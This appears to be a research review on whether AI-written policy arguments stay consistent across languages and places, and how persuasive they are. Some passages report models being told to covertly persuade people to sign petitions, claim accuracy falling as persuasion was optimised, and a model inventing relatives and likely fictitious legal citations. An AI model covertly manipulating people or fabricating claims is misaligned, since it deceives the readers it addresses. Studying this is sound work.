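# Do AI-written policy arguments stay consistent across contexts, cultures and languages?

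## What it means for a policy argument to be consistent

A policy argument is a case for or against a public measure, such as a tax, a ban or a charge for driving into town. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write such arguments on request, in dozens of languages and about any country the user names. They also answer direct questions about what a government should do. People who rely on these answers have reason to want an argument to stay the same when only the language of the question changes, but to change when it is applied to a place where the facts behind it are false.

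A model learns to write in two stages. First, a developer trains it to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which for most models is largely English, with far less text in other languages. The model therefore learns to write about road tolls in Swedish partly from Swedish text and partly from whatever carries over from English. Then people, or another model following written instructions, compare candidate replies, and the developer trains the model to make the preferred kind more likely. Neither stage guarantees that the model's Swedish and English answers to the same question will agree.

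### The parts of an argument

Fairclough and Fairclough (2011), in *Practical reasoning in political discourse*, analysed the British government's case for its response to the 2008 financial crisis. In their account, an argument about what to do has a goal, a premise that some action will achieve the goal, a description of the present circumstances, and a value that limits which actions are acceptable. In their example, any way of cutting a cake will share it among ten children, but if the value is fairness, only ten equal slices are acceptable.

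Boiled down, that gives four parts: value premises (with the goal among them), factual premises about what causes what, premises about the local setting, and a conclusion. Stockholm has charged drivers since January 2006 for crossing a ring of toll points around its inner city on weekdays. A case for the charge might run like this:

- Value premises: people's time is worth saving, and poorer residents should not carry the cost of saving it.
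- Factual premise: a charge persuades some drivers to leave the car at home, so the queues shorten.
- Setting: the roads into the centre jam, and most people who travel in at rush hour use public transport anyway.
- Conclusion: Stockholm should charge.

The figures support this argument. Traffic across the toll ring fell by about 20% when the charge came in, according to Börjesson, in *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*, and public transport carried roughly 75% of rush-hour trips across it. Still, Fairclough and Fairclough stress that people weigh such reasons against each other and that one can override another. Losing a premise therefore weakens the conclusion but, unlike in a proof, does not always defeat it.

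### The same city in another language

A model's policy arguments are consistent if they reach the same judgement when nothing relevant to the question has changed. Asking about Stockholm's congestion charge in Arabic instead of English does not change the effect on traffic, so a model that supports the charge in English and opposes it in Arabic, given the same facts, is inconsistent.

The philosophical backing for this demand is universalizability, a thesis of the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare (1919–2002). Lemasters explains in *Hare on Universalizability* that anyone who makes a moral judgement about one case must make the same judgement about every case that is like it in the relevant respects, or contradict themselves. In Hare's own example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors jail their debtors. B would like to say "I ought to have A jailed", but the principle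 behind that judgement would also have C jail B. If B cannot accept this, B must either withdraw the judgement about A or find a difference between the two cases that B would still count if the roles were reversed.

This leaves room for local detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* credits Hare with separating two ideas that earlier philosophers had confused. A rule is universal if it names no individuals, and general if it covers a wide class of cases. "Charge drivers in every city" is universal and very general. "Charge drivers in jammed cities where most commuters can take a train" is much more specific but just as universal, because it names no city. Hare's thesis excludes only a rule like "charge drivers in Stockholm, because it is Stockholm".

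Alasdair MacIntyre, one of Hare's critics, pointed to the pacifist who says "I ought not to fight" but declines to condemn responsible people who do. The pacifist seems to be making a moral judgement without extending it to others. MacIntyre concluded that Hare had taken a liberal political ideal, one standard for everybody, and written it into the meaning of the word "moral". The objection is somewhat persuasive for private conscience, but less so for a road toll, where a government decides for everybody at once and a common standard is roughly what its citizens expect.

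Don Locke raised a more awkward objection. He thought the thesis reduced to the triviality that cases are alike unless they are different. Hare offers role reversal as a check on special pleading, but the thesis doesn't specify which differences matter. Anyone who tests a model for consistency has to decide that beforehand, and the test is only as good as that decision. Treating the language of the question as irrelevant is fairly safe, since it is hard to think of a moral view on which it affects whether Stockholm should charge drivers.

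It is only fairly safe because the language of a question can hint at where the person asking lives. Someone who asks in Swedish about "the city centre", without naming a city, probably lives in Sweden. A model that answers about Stockholm has adapted to a guessed setting, which may be sensible. Naming the city in the question removes most of the ambiguity.

Language and culture can also vary separately. People speak Spanish in both Madrid and Mexico City, and people in Helsinki may ask about their own streets in Finnish or Swedish. Culture here means what people in a place value and how they live. An experimenter who compares an English question about Boston with a Spanish question about Lima changes the language, the culture and the bus network at once, and cannot tell which of them changed the answer.

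### The same charge in another city

Gothenburg, a city of half a million people, introduced its own charge in 2013. Public transport carried only about 25% of the rush-hour trips across the toll ring there. The factual premise also holds in Gothenburg. Börjesson reports that traffic across the ring fell by about 12%, and that queuing time on the worst stretches fell by 30 to 50% in both cities. The value premise about poorer residents is a problem for the argument in Gothenburg, because many low-income commuters depend on their cars and most residents lose on balance. A model that defends Gothenburg's charge by pointing out that most commuters take the train makes the opposite mistake from the one in Arabic, because it keeps an argument it should have changed. Warranted adaptation means changing an argument or a judgement because a relevant fact or value of the setting has changed.

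If the city had no public transport, the premise that most people can get to work without paying would certainly fail, and the charge would no longer be fair. It might still reduce traffic, even though drivers would have nothing to switch to. In *Not invented here*, Börjesson, Brundell-Freij and Eliasson (2014) varied the supply of public transport in a computer model of Stockholm and found that the charge's effect on traffic barely changed. The benefit to society depended much more on how bad the congestion was to begin with. This is a simulation of one city, and the result may not apply to a place with no buses at all, but it is a good reason to check which premise fails before rewriting the argument.

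Whether the conclusion fails too depends on how one weighs the total benefit against its distribution. West and Börjesson (2015), in *The Gothenburg Congestion charges*, calculated that the charge brings a net benefit to society but is regressive, taking a larger share of income from people who earn less. Someone who cares only about the total can still support the charge. The findings on Stockholm conflict. West and Börjesson cite earlier work that found the Stockholm charge progressive, while Börjesson's later paper calls it regressive, though less of a problem than Gothenburg's. A model could reasonably follow either finding, as long as it follows the same one in English and Swedish.

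The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright is a central figure in the literature on the general problem. In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, Cartwright (2012) separates the claim that a policy "works somewhere" from the claim that it "will work for us". Her main example is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where extra food for children and lessons for their mothers helped reduce malnutrition. Bangladesh copied the programme, but after six years malnutrition was as common in the programme areas as outside them, although the mothers there had learned a good deal. Families had used the project's food to replace the child's usual share, which went to someone else. Men did the shopping, and in many joint households the mother-in-law ran the kitchen, so the mothers taught by the programme did not control the food.

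Cartwright puts the point in an equation:

Y(u) = a(u) + b(u)X(u) + W(u)

Here Y is the outcome for a person u, X is the policy, a is that person's starting point and W combines the other causes. The policy's effect on that person is b, which depends on what Cartwright calls support factors, the things that must be in place for the policy to have any effect. A randomized trial, which assigns the policy to people by lot, measures the average of b among the people in the trial. Barring coincidence, that average will be the same in a new place only if the mix of support factors is the same there.

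As an invented example, suppose the city charge leaves everyone who can take a train one unit better off and everyone else one unit worse off. In a city where three quarters of people can take a train, the average effect is 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5. In a city where only a quarter can, it is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. The same causal law therefore produces average effects with opposite signs in the two cities.

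So an adviser needs to know that the policy can play the same causal role in the new place, and that at least some people there have the full set of support factors (*Knowing what we are talking about*, 2013). Which factors belong in the set depends on how the policy works. Hardie (2012), who wrote the book *Evidence-Based Policy* with Cartwright, gives the example of security cameras. If cameras work by deterrence, there must be enough police nearby to make an arrest likely, but it may not matter whether the footage would stand up in court.

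Argument transfer applies the same discipline to a whole argument. It means reusing the argument in a new setting after checking which premises still hold there and replacing those that don't. For Gothenburg, the premise about congestion holds in a narrower form, since the jams cluster around one highway hub. The premise about traffic holds, but the one about poorer residents fails. The obvious replacement is that the revenue would fund local buses. New York argues along these lines for the charge it began in January 2025. The MTA's *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (2026), the transport authority's own account of the first year, reports 11% fewer vehicles and more than $550 million in net revenue, which goes towards public transport. Gothenburg spends its revenue mainly on a rail tunnel that chiefly benefits commuters from surrounding towns, so the repaired argument supports a different charge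 from the one Gothenburg has.

Cartwright warns against both adopting programmes that will fail and rejecting programmes that would have worked. A model that stops recommending the charge for every city unlike Stockholm makes the second error, and readers could easily mistake its caution for sensitivity to context.

### The same facts, other values

Suppose a third city has the same trains and traffic as Stockholm, but its residents value the freedom to drive more than sharing burdens fairly. People disagree about whether the conclusion should change. This is part of a wider dispute over whether advice should vary by culture at all.

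The main ethical theories treat residents' frustration with the charge differently. Utilitarian ethics judges an action by its consequences for everyone's well-being. Deontological ethics holds that some duties and rights bind us even when breaking them would do more good. Virtue ethics asks what a person of good character would do. A utilitarian will normally count the frustration against the charge and, if there is enough of it, conclude that the charge should be dropped. A deontologist who thinks that poorer residents have a right to fair treatment will not let the majority's preferences override that right.

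Hare's work tends to support counting the residents' wishes. His later theory, a kind of utilitarianism, requires a moral judgement to give equal weight to the preferences of everyone it affects, and the description "any city whose people want this" names no particular city. Hare (1998) also held in *Prescriptivism* that the descriptive element of morality differs between cultures while the prescriptive element stays constant. Two cities may therefore apply the word "fair" to different arrangements and still both use "ought" to direct what people do. Hare's view does not oblige an adviser to side with the local majority, because the preferences of the people it outvotes also count.

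Psychologists also describe such differences using moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers use questionnaires to measure how much weight people give to each. The theory describes what people care about, but not whether they are right to care about it, so a model whose answers match a country's average profile does not necessarily give good advice.

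Local attitudes can also change quickly. Börjesson reports that public support rose in both Swedish cities once the charges began, then fell after later revisions raised the charges. In Stockholm, people seem not to have noticed more than half of the change in their own attitudes, according to *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*. An argument fitted to what residents believed the month before the charge started would soon have been out of date.

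### Counting changed verdicts

The usual measure of consistency is the flip rate, the share of cases in which a model's verdict changes between two versions of the same question. Suppose a model is asked whether each of 200 cities should introduce a charge, first in English and then in Swedish. It answers yes for 120 cities in each language, but 15 cities change from yes to no and another 15 from no to yes. The flip rate is 30 out of 200, or 15%, which comparing the totals would not reveal.

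Some of those flips would have happened anyway, because a model can give different answers to the identical question on different runs. If asking twice in English changes 16 verdicts out of 200, repetition alone produces a flip rate of 8%, and only the excess over that is evidence about language. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured the flip rate from repetition for GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all well behind the models in use in December 2026. The models judged everyday personal conflicts that people had posted online in early 2025. Repetition changed the verdict in roughly 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the model. Trivial edits to the text flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is about what repetition would produce. The study separated these edits from ones that added a new claim, such as that the narrator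 had behaved this way before, because a changed verdict might then be a reasonable response to new information.

A low flip rate is desirable only when the verdict should stay the same. If an experimenter removes the trains from 50 cities where the case for the charge depended on them, and the model changes its verdict in 10, the flip rate is 20% and the model has probably failed to account for the missing trains in the other 40. The flip rate also does not measure the quality of a model's reasons. One model might still support Gothenburg's charge after replacing the premise about trains with one about spending the revenue on buses. Another might still support it while praising a rail network that most commuters do not use. Both score zero flips, so the difference is visible only to someone who reads the two arguments.

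## Experiments on readers: does AI-written policy text persuade as well as human text?

Reading two arguments side by side is slow, and most researchers have instead measured whether a text changes its readers' minds, which is easier to count. In the standard experiment, participants rate their support for a policy, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. They are then randomly assigned to read a message written by a model, a message written by a person, or a neutral text on an unrelated subject, and they rate the policy again afterwards.

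Suppose average support for a congestion charge rises from 50 to 54 among people who read a model's argument for it, and from 50 to 51 among people who read about the history of skiing. The model's text then had an effect of 3 points. The experiment includes the neutral group because people, like models, give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice.

### Early models against ordinary writers

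Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran three such experiments in November and December 2022, with 4,829 Americans in all. The texts came from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, several generations behind the models in use in December 2026. For the first experiment, GPT-3 wrote 50 messages of about 200 words in favour of a total smoking ban in public places. Ordinary people who already leaned towards the ban wrote another 50, with a $100 bonus for the most persuasive. Another group of participants read a GPT-3 message that someone else had picked as the best of five.

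The effects below are in points on the 101-point scale, compared with the neutral text.

| Policy | Model's text | Ordinary writer's text | Model's text picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public smoking ban (1,203 people) | 3.62 | 3.36 | 5.04 |
| Assault weapons ban (2,016 people) | 1.81 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Carbon tax, child tax credit, parental leave or automatic voter registration (1,610 people) | 3.15 | not tested | not tested |

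These effects are small, though typical of research on political persuasion. The gap between model and human texts was even smaller, and its direction varied between experiments. On the weapons ban, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 1.74 points in the human writers' favour to 0.70 in the model's. Picking the best of five messages did not reliably increase persuasion.

About 94% of the people who read a model's text thought that a human had written it. They still rated its author as better informed, more logical and less angry than the human writers, who scored higher for storytelling and, less reliably, for uniqueness. Bai and colleagues tested statistically whether these impressions could account for the change in support. The persuasive effect of the model texts was associated with facts, logic and a dispassionate voice, and that of the human texts with originality. The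 researchers warn that such an analysis cannot establish what caused the change. Finding out whether the arguments themselves differ requires comparing the texts.

### Professional writers and labels

People recruited online are a fairly weak benchmark for political writing. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, collected messages from professional political consultants and tested them against GPT-4's on 4,955 Americans. The messages argued for and against three statements: vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, US elections are rigged, and deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration.

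On average, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the consultants, by 3.0 points when arguing for a statement and 2.4 when arguing against. The whole advantage came from the right-leaning side of each issue, with no significant difference on the left-leaning sides. GPT-4 led by 6.3 points against vaccine mandates, by 4.1 on rigged elections and by 3.4 for deportations, although the last result is not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The results do not show whether GPT-4 was unusually good at right-leaning arguments or the consultants were unusually bad at them.

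The researchers also tried persona prompts that told GPT-4 to write as a Democrat or a Republican. Matching the persona to the reader's party was not significantly more persuasive overall than a plain request. Readers identified the intended party only 46% of the time, so GPT-4 may have imitated partisans poorly.

Most participants in such experiments don't know that they are reading a model's work, but telling them may not make the text less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) labelled policy messages as written by an AI or by a human, or left them unlabelled. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels had no significant effect on that shift, on how accurate people thought the message was or on their willingness to share it. Disbelief doesn't explain this, because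 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it. However, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites work in which an AI label made a text less persuasive, so the question is not entirely settled.

### More persuasive, less accurate

The largest study used conversations instead of single messages. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in Science, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues between December 2024 and May 2025. The newest models were GPT-4.5, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o and Grok-3-beta. The paper reports 76,977 participants, all UK adults, but a summary of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* reports 42,357, possibly because some people held more than one conversation.

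A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points (41%) more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points (52%). A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages in the United States, but the British experiments are much larger, so their result is more reliable for the models they tested.

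The researchers then varied the instructions. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing, in which the model argues from the listener's values, did significantly worse than the plain instruction. Giving the model information about the listener added only 0.4 points on average. The models gained more from adding claims than from adapting to the listener, and each extra checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

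More of the claims were false when the instructions called for facts and evidence. A language model searched the web and rated each claim, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, it rated 81% of claims as accurate. With instructions to use facts and evidence, the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

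Training had a similar effect. The researchers built a reward model, which predicts how persuasive a reply will be, and used it to choose among at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn. In open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

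The evidence suggests that the false claims didn't make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Accuracy and persuasiveness also don't always trade off. Training open models to imitate successful conversations made them 4.9 points more accurate and left their persuasiveness about the same. The more likely explanation for the errors is that a model that has to produce 25 facts in a conversation gets more of them wrong.

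### The pooled evidence and newer models

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined the studies that compared models directly with people. Their search ended in May 2025 and their criteria left seven studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate results. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To put different scales on a common footing they used Hedges' g, which is roughly:

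g = (average for model texts − average for human texts) / standard deviation of individual answers

The pooled effect size (g) was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. On a 100-point scale where individual answers have a standard deviation of 25, the models would be half a point ahead, with a confidence interval from about 1 point behind to 2 points ahead.

Although the average difference is near zero, models probably did better than people in some settings and worse in others, since about 76% of the variation between the results was beyond what chance would produce. It is hard to say which settings from only 12 results. A combined analysis suggested that models do relatively better in conversation than in single messages, but Hölbling and colleagues caution that this analysis may be fitting noise. Two of the 12 results measured how effective readers thought a message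 was, which can differ from whether it changed their minds.

Newer models seem to have become more persuasive than human campaign material. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments on 19,145 participants, run in August and November 2025. In the first, conversations with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds.

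The comparison is uneven because the typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. But format is probably not the whole explanation, because an earlier experiment in a similar setting found no significant difference in persuasiveness between an older Claude model and humans.

The second experiment tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 (an effect of 18.7 points), GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8), all about a year old or more by December 2026. It also complicates the British finding about facts. When Chen and colleagues reused an instruction to concentrate on information, adapted from the British study, Claude's effect rose from 17.4 to 20.3 points but GPT-5's fell from 20.4 to 11.0. An instruction that makes one model more persuasive may therefore not do the same for another.

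Persuasion may also affect behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers instructed frontier models to get participants to sign real UK petitions without revealing this aim.

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers instructed the model to persuade, which is not how most people use a chatbot. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had American voters discuss a policy issue with models that were either instructed to argue one side or left to answer normally. The instructions shifted attitudes by more than 10 percentage points relative to ordinary conversations. Ordinary conversations had no detectable effect, and the experiment was large enough to rule out even the smallest shift that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. The persuasion results therefore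 apply much more to someone who asks a model to draft a campaign leaflet than to someone who asks it a question about road tolls.

### Sounding persuasive and arguing well

In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the impression an argument makes from its logic. They built PERSUASIO, a platform on which people and models debate under formal rules. A debater can make a claim, ask why, give a reason, question a statement, concede or retract. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own, and a debate that goes on too long is a draw.

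The platform produced 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in the UK. The debaters were 13 computer science students and three models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium). Each model debated alone, as a team of cooperating agents, and as a team with a database of arguments, which made nine machine debaters. Then 3,234 UK residents read pairs of short excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker, making 9,702 judgements.

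To turn wins into rankings, the researchers gave each debater i a strength θᵢ, chosen so that the chance of i beating j fits the data:

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

Two debaters of equal strength each win half the time. The researchers fitted one set of strengths to the readers' choices and another to the formal outcomes of the debates.

The nine machine debaters took the top nine places in the readers' ranking. In the formal ranking, students took five of the top ten places, including first. The student who came first ranked fifteenth with readers, while the readers' favourite, GPT-4o with agents and a database, came thirteenth in the formal ranking. The two rankings ordered 38% of all pairs of debaters differently. Adding agents and a database tended to improve a model's standing with readers but did not reliably help it win.

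Robinson and colleagues read this as a gap between rhetorical polish and sound argument. The two rankings clearly differ, but the formal one is a weak measure of soundness. Each model decided whether it had conceded, so a model that rarely conceded could avoid defeat however poor its reasons were. The rules also don't check whether a premise is true, let alone true of the place under discussion. Students filled the bottom eight places in the formal ranking, which makes it hard to say that people in general argued better than the models. The researchers report no significance tests, and with 22 debaters a few different outcomes could reorder the list. Still, PERSUASIO shows that readers' preferences are a poor substitute for at least one other way of judging a debate.

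### Readers in other countries and languages

Most of these experiments recruited Americans, although the largest took place in the UK. Hölbling and colleagues note that every study in their meta-analysis recruited from online panels, mainly in the United States. None of the experiments above showed the same policy text to readers in several countries. The closest is work by Lin and colleagues (2025), which, according to Chen and colleagues, tested 12 models across three elections. But different elections have different candidates, so the arguments change along with the audience.

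Cartwright warns that a policy that works in one place may not work in another. The same applies to persuasive texts, because a text's average effect depends on the mix of people who read it. In Bai's first two experiments, the model texts moved strong Republicans about 5 points less than strong Democrats. The same text could therefore have a different average effect in a country with a different mix of political loyalties, even if each type of reader responded as in the United States.

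The best evidence on a second language comes from charity advertising. In *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025), writers produced appeals for the World Wildlife Fund in English and Spanish with help from the model Llama 3.1. Those who started with the Spanish assistant relied less on the English one afterwards, as if its weaknesses in Spanish carried over to English. Other participants then read an appeal and divided £1.50 between themselves and the charity.

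Donations barely varied with how the appeal was written, although there was moderate evidence that appeals written by people alone raised less. Readers could not reliably tell which appeals a model had written. In one group, Spanish-speaking women, those who believed a model had written the appeal gave substantially less and were much more likely to give nothing.

This result is in tension with the null result on labels. One possible reason is that Gallegos and colleagues assigned the labels at random, whereas the donors formed their own beliefs about authorship, and a woman who disliked an appeal may have been more likely to think AI wrote it. The result also covers only one subgroup, and giving to a wildlife charity is different from supporting a tax. Still, it suggests that a finding about AI authorship in one population may not hold in another.

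Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, varied the apparent nationality of the model instead. In April 2026, they had 403 American adults debate either government surveillance or the effects of social media with a chatbot introduced as American ("DiscoveryAI") or Chinese ("ZhengheAI"). Both were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's view. Participants initially trusted the Chinese chatbot's intentions less, but it changed their minds about as much as the American one did, and statistical tests for the absence of a difference largely supported this result. All the participants were American, so the experiment did not test how audiences in other countries respond.

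### Persuading people with the wrong premise

An argument can persuade readers in one country and fail in another, and the standard design cannot detect this. The choice of issues makes the problem worse. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues assembled most of their 707 issues, they had GPT-4o remove topics too specific to Britain to make sense in, for example, the United States. That is reasonable in a study of persuasion in general, but it excludes many of the questions on which local facts matter most.

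Suppose a model writes a leaflet for Gothenburg that reuses a premise about Stockholm commuters' use of public transport. Residents who don't know the local figures may well find the leaflet convincing, and a persuasion experiment would count it as a success.

Checking the claims one by one would catch this error, but not a subtler version. If the leaflet correctly reports how much Stockholm's charge cut traffic, a fact-checker will pass the sentence. The fact-checker would have to assess the whole argument to judge whether that figure supports a charge in Gothenburg, where traffic fell less.

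An experimenter could test this by randomly giving Gothenburg residents either a leaflet with the Stockholm premises or one with premises checked against their own city. The checked leaflet may be less persuasive. Chen and colleagues found that hedging and admitting trade-offs went with smaller changes of attitude in the conversations they studied. That is only a correlation, and a chatbot may hedge more with people who are already resisting. But an honest case for Gothenburg's charge has to admit that it is regressive, and training a model to maximise persuasion would reward leaving that out.

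## Comparisons of texts: similar tone, narrower arguments

Some researchers compare AI-written and human-written texts directly instead of testing them on readers, because a leaflet can persuade readers even if it relies on another city's figures. They give a model a task that people have already done, such as commenting on a proposed regulation, and look at how the texts differ.

Two texts can match in tone and framing but make different claims. Suppose two residents write to their city about a planned congestion charge. Both write politely, quote a statistic and appeal to fairness, but one wants an exemption for night-shift nurses and the other wants the city to drop the plan.

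Researchers can easily compare style by counting words, but comparing content is harder because someone has to decide whether two differently worded sentences make the same point. When there are hundreds of thousands of sentences to compare, researchers usually leave that decision to a model judge, a language model that labels or grades the texts in a study.

### Public comments on American rules

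Before a US federal agency issues a regulation, it normally publishes a proposal, invites comments from anyone and answers the significant ones. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collects 42.3 million of these comments, sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. In a sample of 1,000 comments matched to provisions of final rules, agencies had adopted the commenter's wording in about 14% of cases.

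Many comments are copies of a form letter, so the researchers grouped near-identical ones and counted each group once. The largest group held about 98,000 comments on national monuments. A language model then split each comment into claims that each made one point about the proposal. For example, it split a letter from the American Civil Liberties Union about a Department of Homeland Security database into five claims, including that an exemption from privacy law could stop people from seeing or correcting their own records.

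The researchers used 558 rulemakings with 43,371 distinct human claims to test GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and two versions of Llama 3, all well behind the models in use in December 2026. They gave each model the provisions of a proposal and had it predict which claims the public would make. They also had it write a full comment, so they could compare framing (such as appealing to a statute's intent) and style (such as citing market trends).

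For each model claim, a program found the three most similar human claims about the same proposal, and a model judge labelled each pair as same, related, different or opposing. Only "same" counted as a match. If a model lists 50 claims and 10 match at least one human claim, its match rate is 20%. The researchers also calculated the share of human claims that the model made. The ranges below cover the five models without persona prompts.

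| | Share of the model's output that people also produced | Share of people's output that the model also produced |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | 72–82% | 47–60% |
| Style | 65–80% | 59–63% |
| Claims | 18–30% | 27–40% |

The models' comments sounded like real ones but mostly made different points. They usually stayed on topic. Between 55% and 63% of their claims addressed an issue people had raised but made a point about it that no commenter had made.

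Part of the gap comes from the way the researchers measured it. The model's framings could match any of about 25 broad groups of human framings for each proposal, whereas a claim had to match one of three specific sentences. Spangher and colleagues also don't report how often one person's claims match other people's, so a 20% match rate may be normal for a single commenter. The judge seems less of a problem, since a human who labelled 52 pairs without seeing its answers agreed with it on 87% of them.

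For a second comparison, the researchers labelled claims from GPT-5 mini and from people by the action requested of the agency and the type of reason given. This comparison doesn't depend on matching.

| | GPT-5 mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a change to the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Opposes it | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Supports it | 2.2% | 12.2% |
| Argues about procedure | 60.3% | 15.7% |
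| Argues from values | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Argues from experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

People often opposed a provision outright, or appealed to fairness or public health. GPT-5 mini usually asked for an amendment, typically on the grounds that a provision was unclear or lacked detail. Its claims rarely included a value premise.

A model assigned these labels, and nobody had yet checked them by hand. The prompt may also have encouraged amendments by asking for a concrete point about a specific provision. Still, GPT-5 mini's task was to predict what the public would say, and it predicted only about a sixth of the opposition.

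### Whose views the models shared

When a model's claim and a human commenter's claim took a position on the same point, the two agreed in 43% to 66% of pairs, depending on the model. Claims from two human commenters agreed in 75% of such pairs. Most models' claims agreed most often with those of government bodies, such as state agencies, and least often with those of labour unions. For GPT-4o mini, the rates were 68% for government bodies and 38% for unions. GPT-5's rates varied less, from 61% for unions to 68% for industry.

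About three quarters of union claims concern safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims. The models agreed less often with safety claims in general, which accounts for roughly half of the difference in agreement between unions and other groups.

Other commenters rarely agree with unions either. Human claims from other proposals, run through the same procedure, agreed with unions 14% of the time and with every other group 23% to 36% of the time. By that standard, the models were no more opposed to unions than the typical commenter, which is a weaker conclusion than the paper's abstract suggests. The "opposing" label is also doubtful, because four other model judges confirmed it in at most a third of the cases they rechecked. Two further judges, however, did reproduce the lower agreement with unions.

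Persona prompts broadened the models' arguments, mostly because the models wrote more claims. The researchers told each model to write as seven kinds of commenter in turn, including a union, a law firm and an ordinary citizen, and pooled the results. The pooled claims covered 12 to 27 percentage points more of what people had said, but four of the five models wrote three to six times as many claims. The share of a model's claims that matched a human claim rose by at most 2.2 points. A model writing as one group was only 4% to 15% more likely than chance to match that group's real claims, and 3% to 7% more likely than chance to match another group's.

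The personas changed the models' stance and voice. GPT-5 agreed with union claims 76% of the time when writing as a government agency and 51% when writing as an individual. Writing as an ordinary citizen about biofuel targets, GPT-5 mini invented friends and cousins who had taken second jobs or left town.

Giving the models information helped more. When GPT-5 could read facts taken from human comments on other rules, its match rate on claims rose from 18.1% to 24.7%. A side experiment on legal citations had a similar result. Real comments cited a statute 15.9% of the time, while the models' claims did so 1.0% of the time. Telling the models to cite the law raised their rate to 85.8%, but the researchers suspect that the citations were mostly fictitious. Giving them retrieved evidence instead raised it to 26.4%.

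The results suggest that the models could take a union's side while lacking information about what unions said about the rule. However, each persona was only a paragraph long, so more detailed ones might work better.

### One argument from five models

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that models from different companies tend to make the same arguments. This makes it more of a problem that each model misses many of the public's points, because the others probably miss the same ones.

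The researchers took their human essays from two American publications. In 195 debates from the New York Times series Room for Debate, invited writers each answered a question in about 350 words. In 61 Boston Review forums, the replies were about 1,150 words long. The researchers compared these 1,487 essays with 23,381 written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7. These models are much newer than those in the study of public comments, though no longer the newest as of December 2026.

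A model judge reduced each essay to one main argument and then identified which arguments in the same debate substantially overlapped. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 pairs, and the judge's overlap labels matched each researcher's 93% of the time.

An argument is unique if it doesn't overlap with any other argument in its group. Suppose five people write about a congestion charge. Three argue that it would shorten queues, one that it would hurt poorer commuters, and one that the city should build a ring road instead. Two of the five arguments are unique, so the unique rate is 40%.

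The rate depends on how many essays one looks at. If someone draws three of the five essays at random, an essay about queues is unique only when the other two drawn are the ones about poorer commuters and the ring road, which happens one time in six. The expected rate is then (3 × 1/6 + 2 × 1) / 5 = 50%. Because smaller samples look more varied, Kim and colleagues compare people and models at the same sample size, using this formula:

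Uₘ = average over all essays i of C(n − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

Here n is the number of essays in the group, m is the sample size, dᵢ is the number of other essays that overlap with essay i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For an essay about queues, n is 5, m is 3 and dᵢ is 2, which gives the one in six above.

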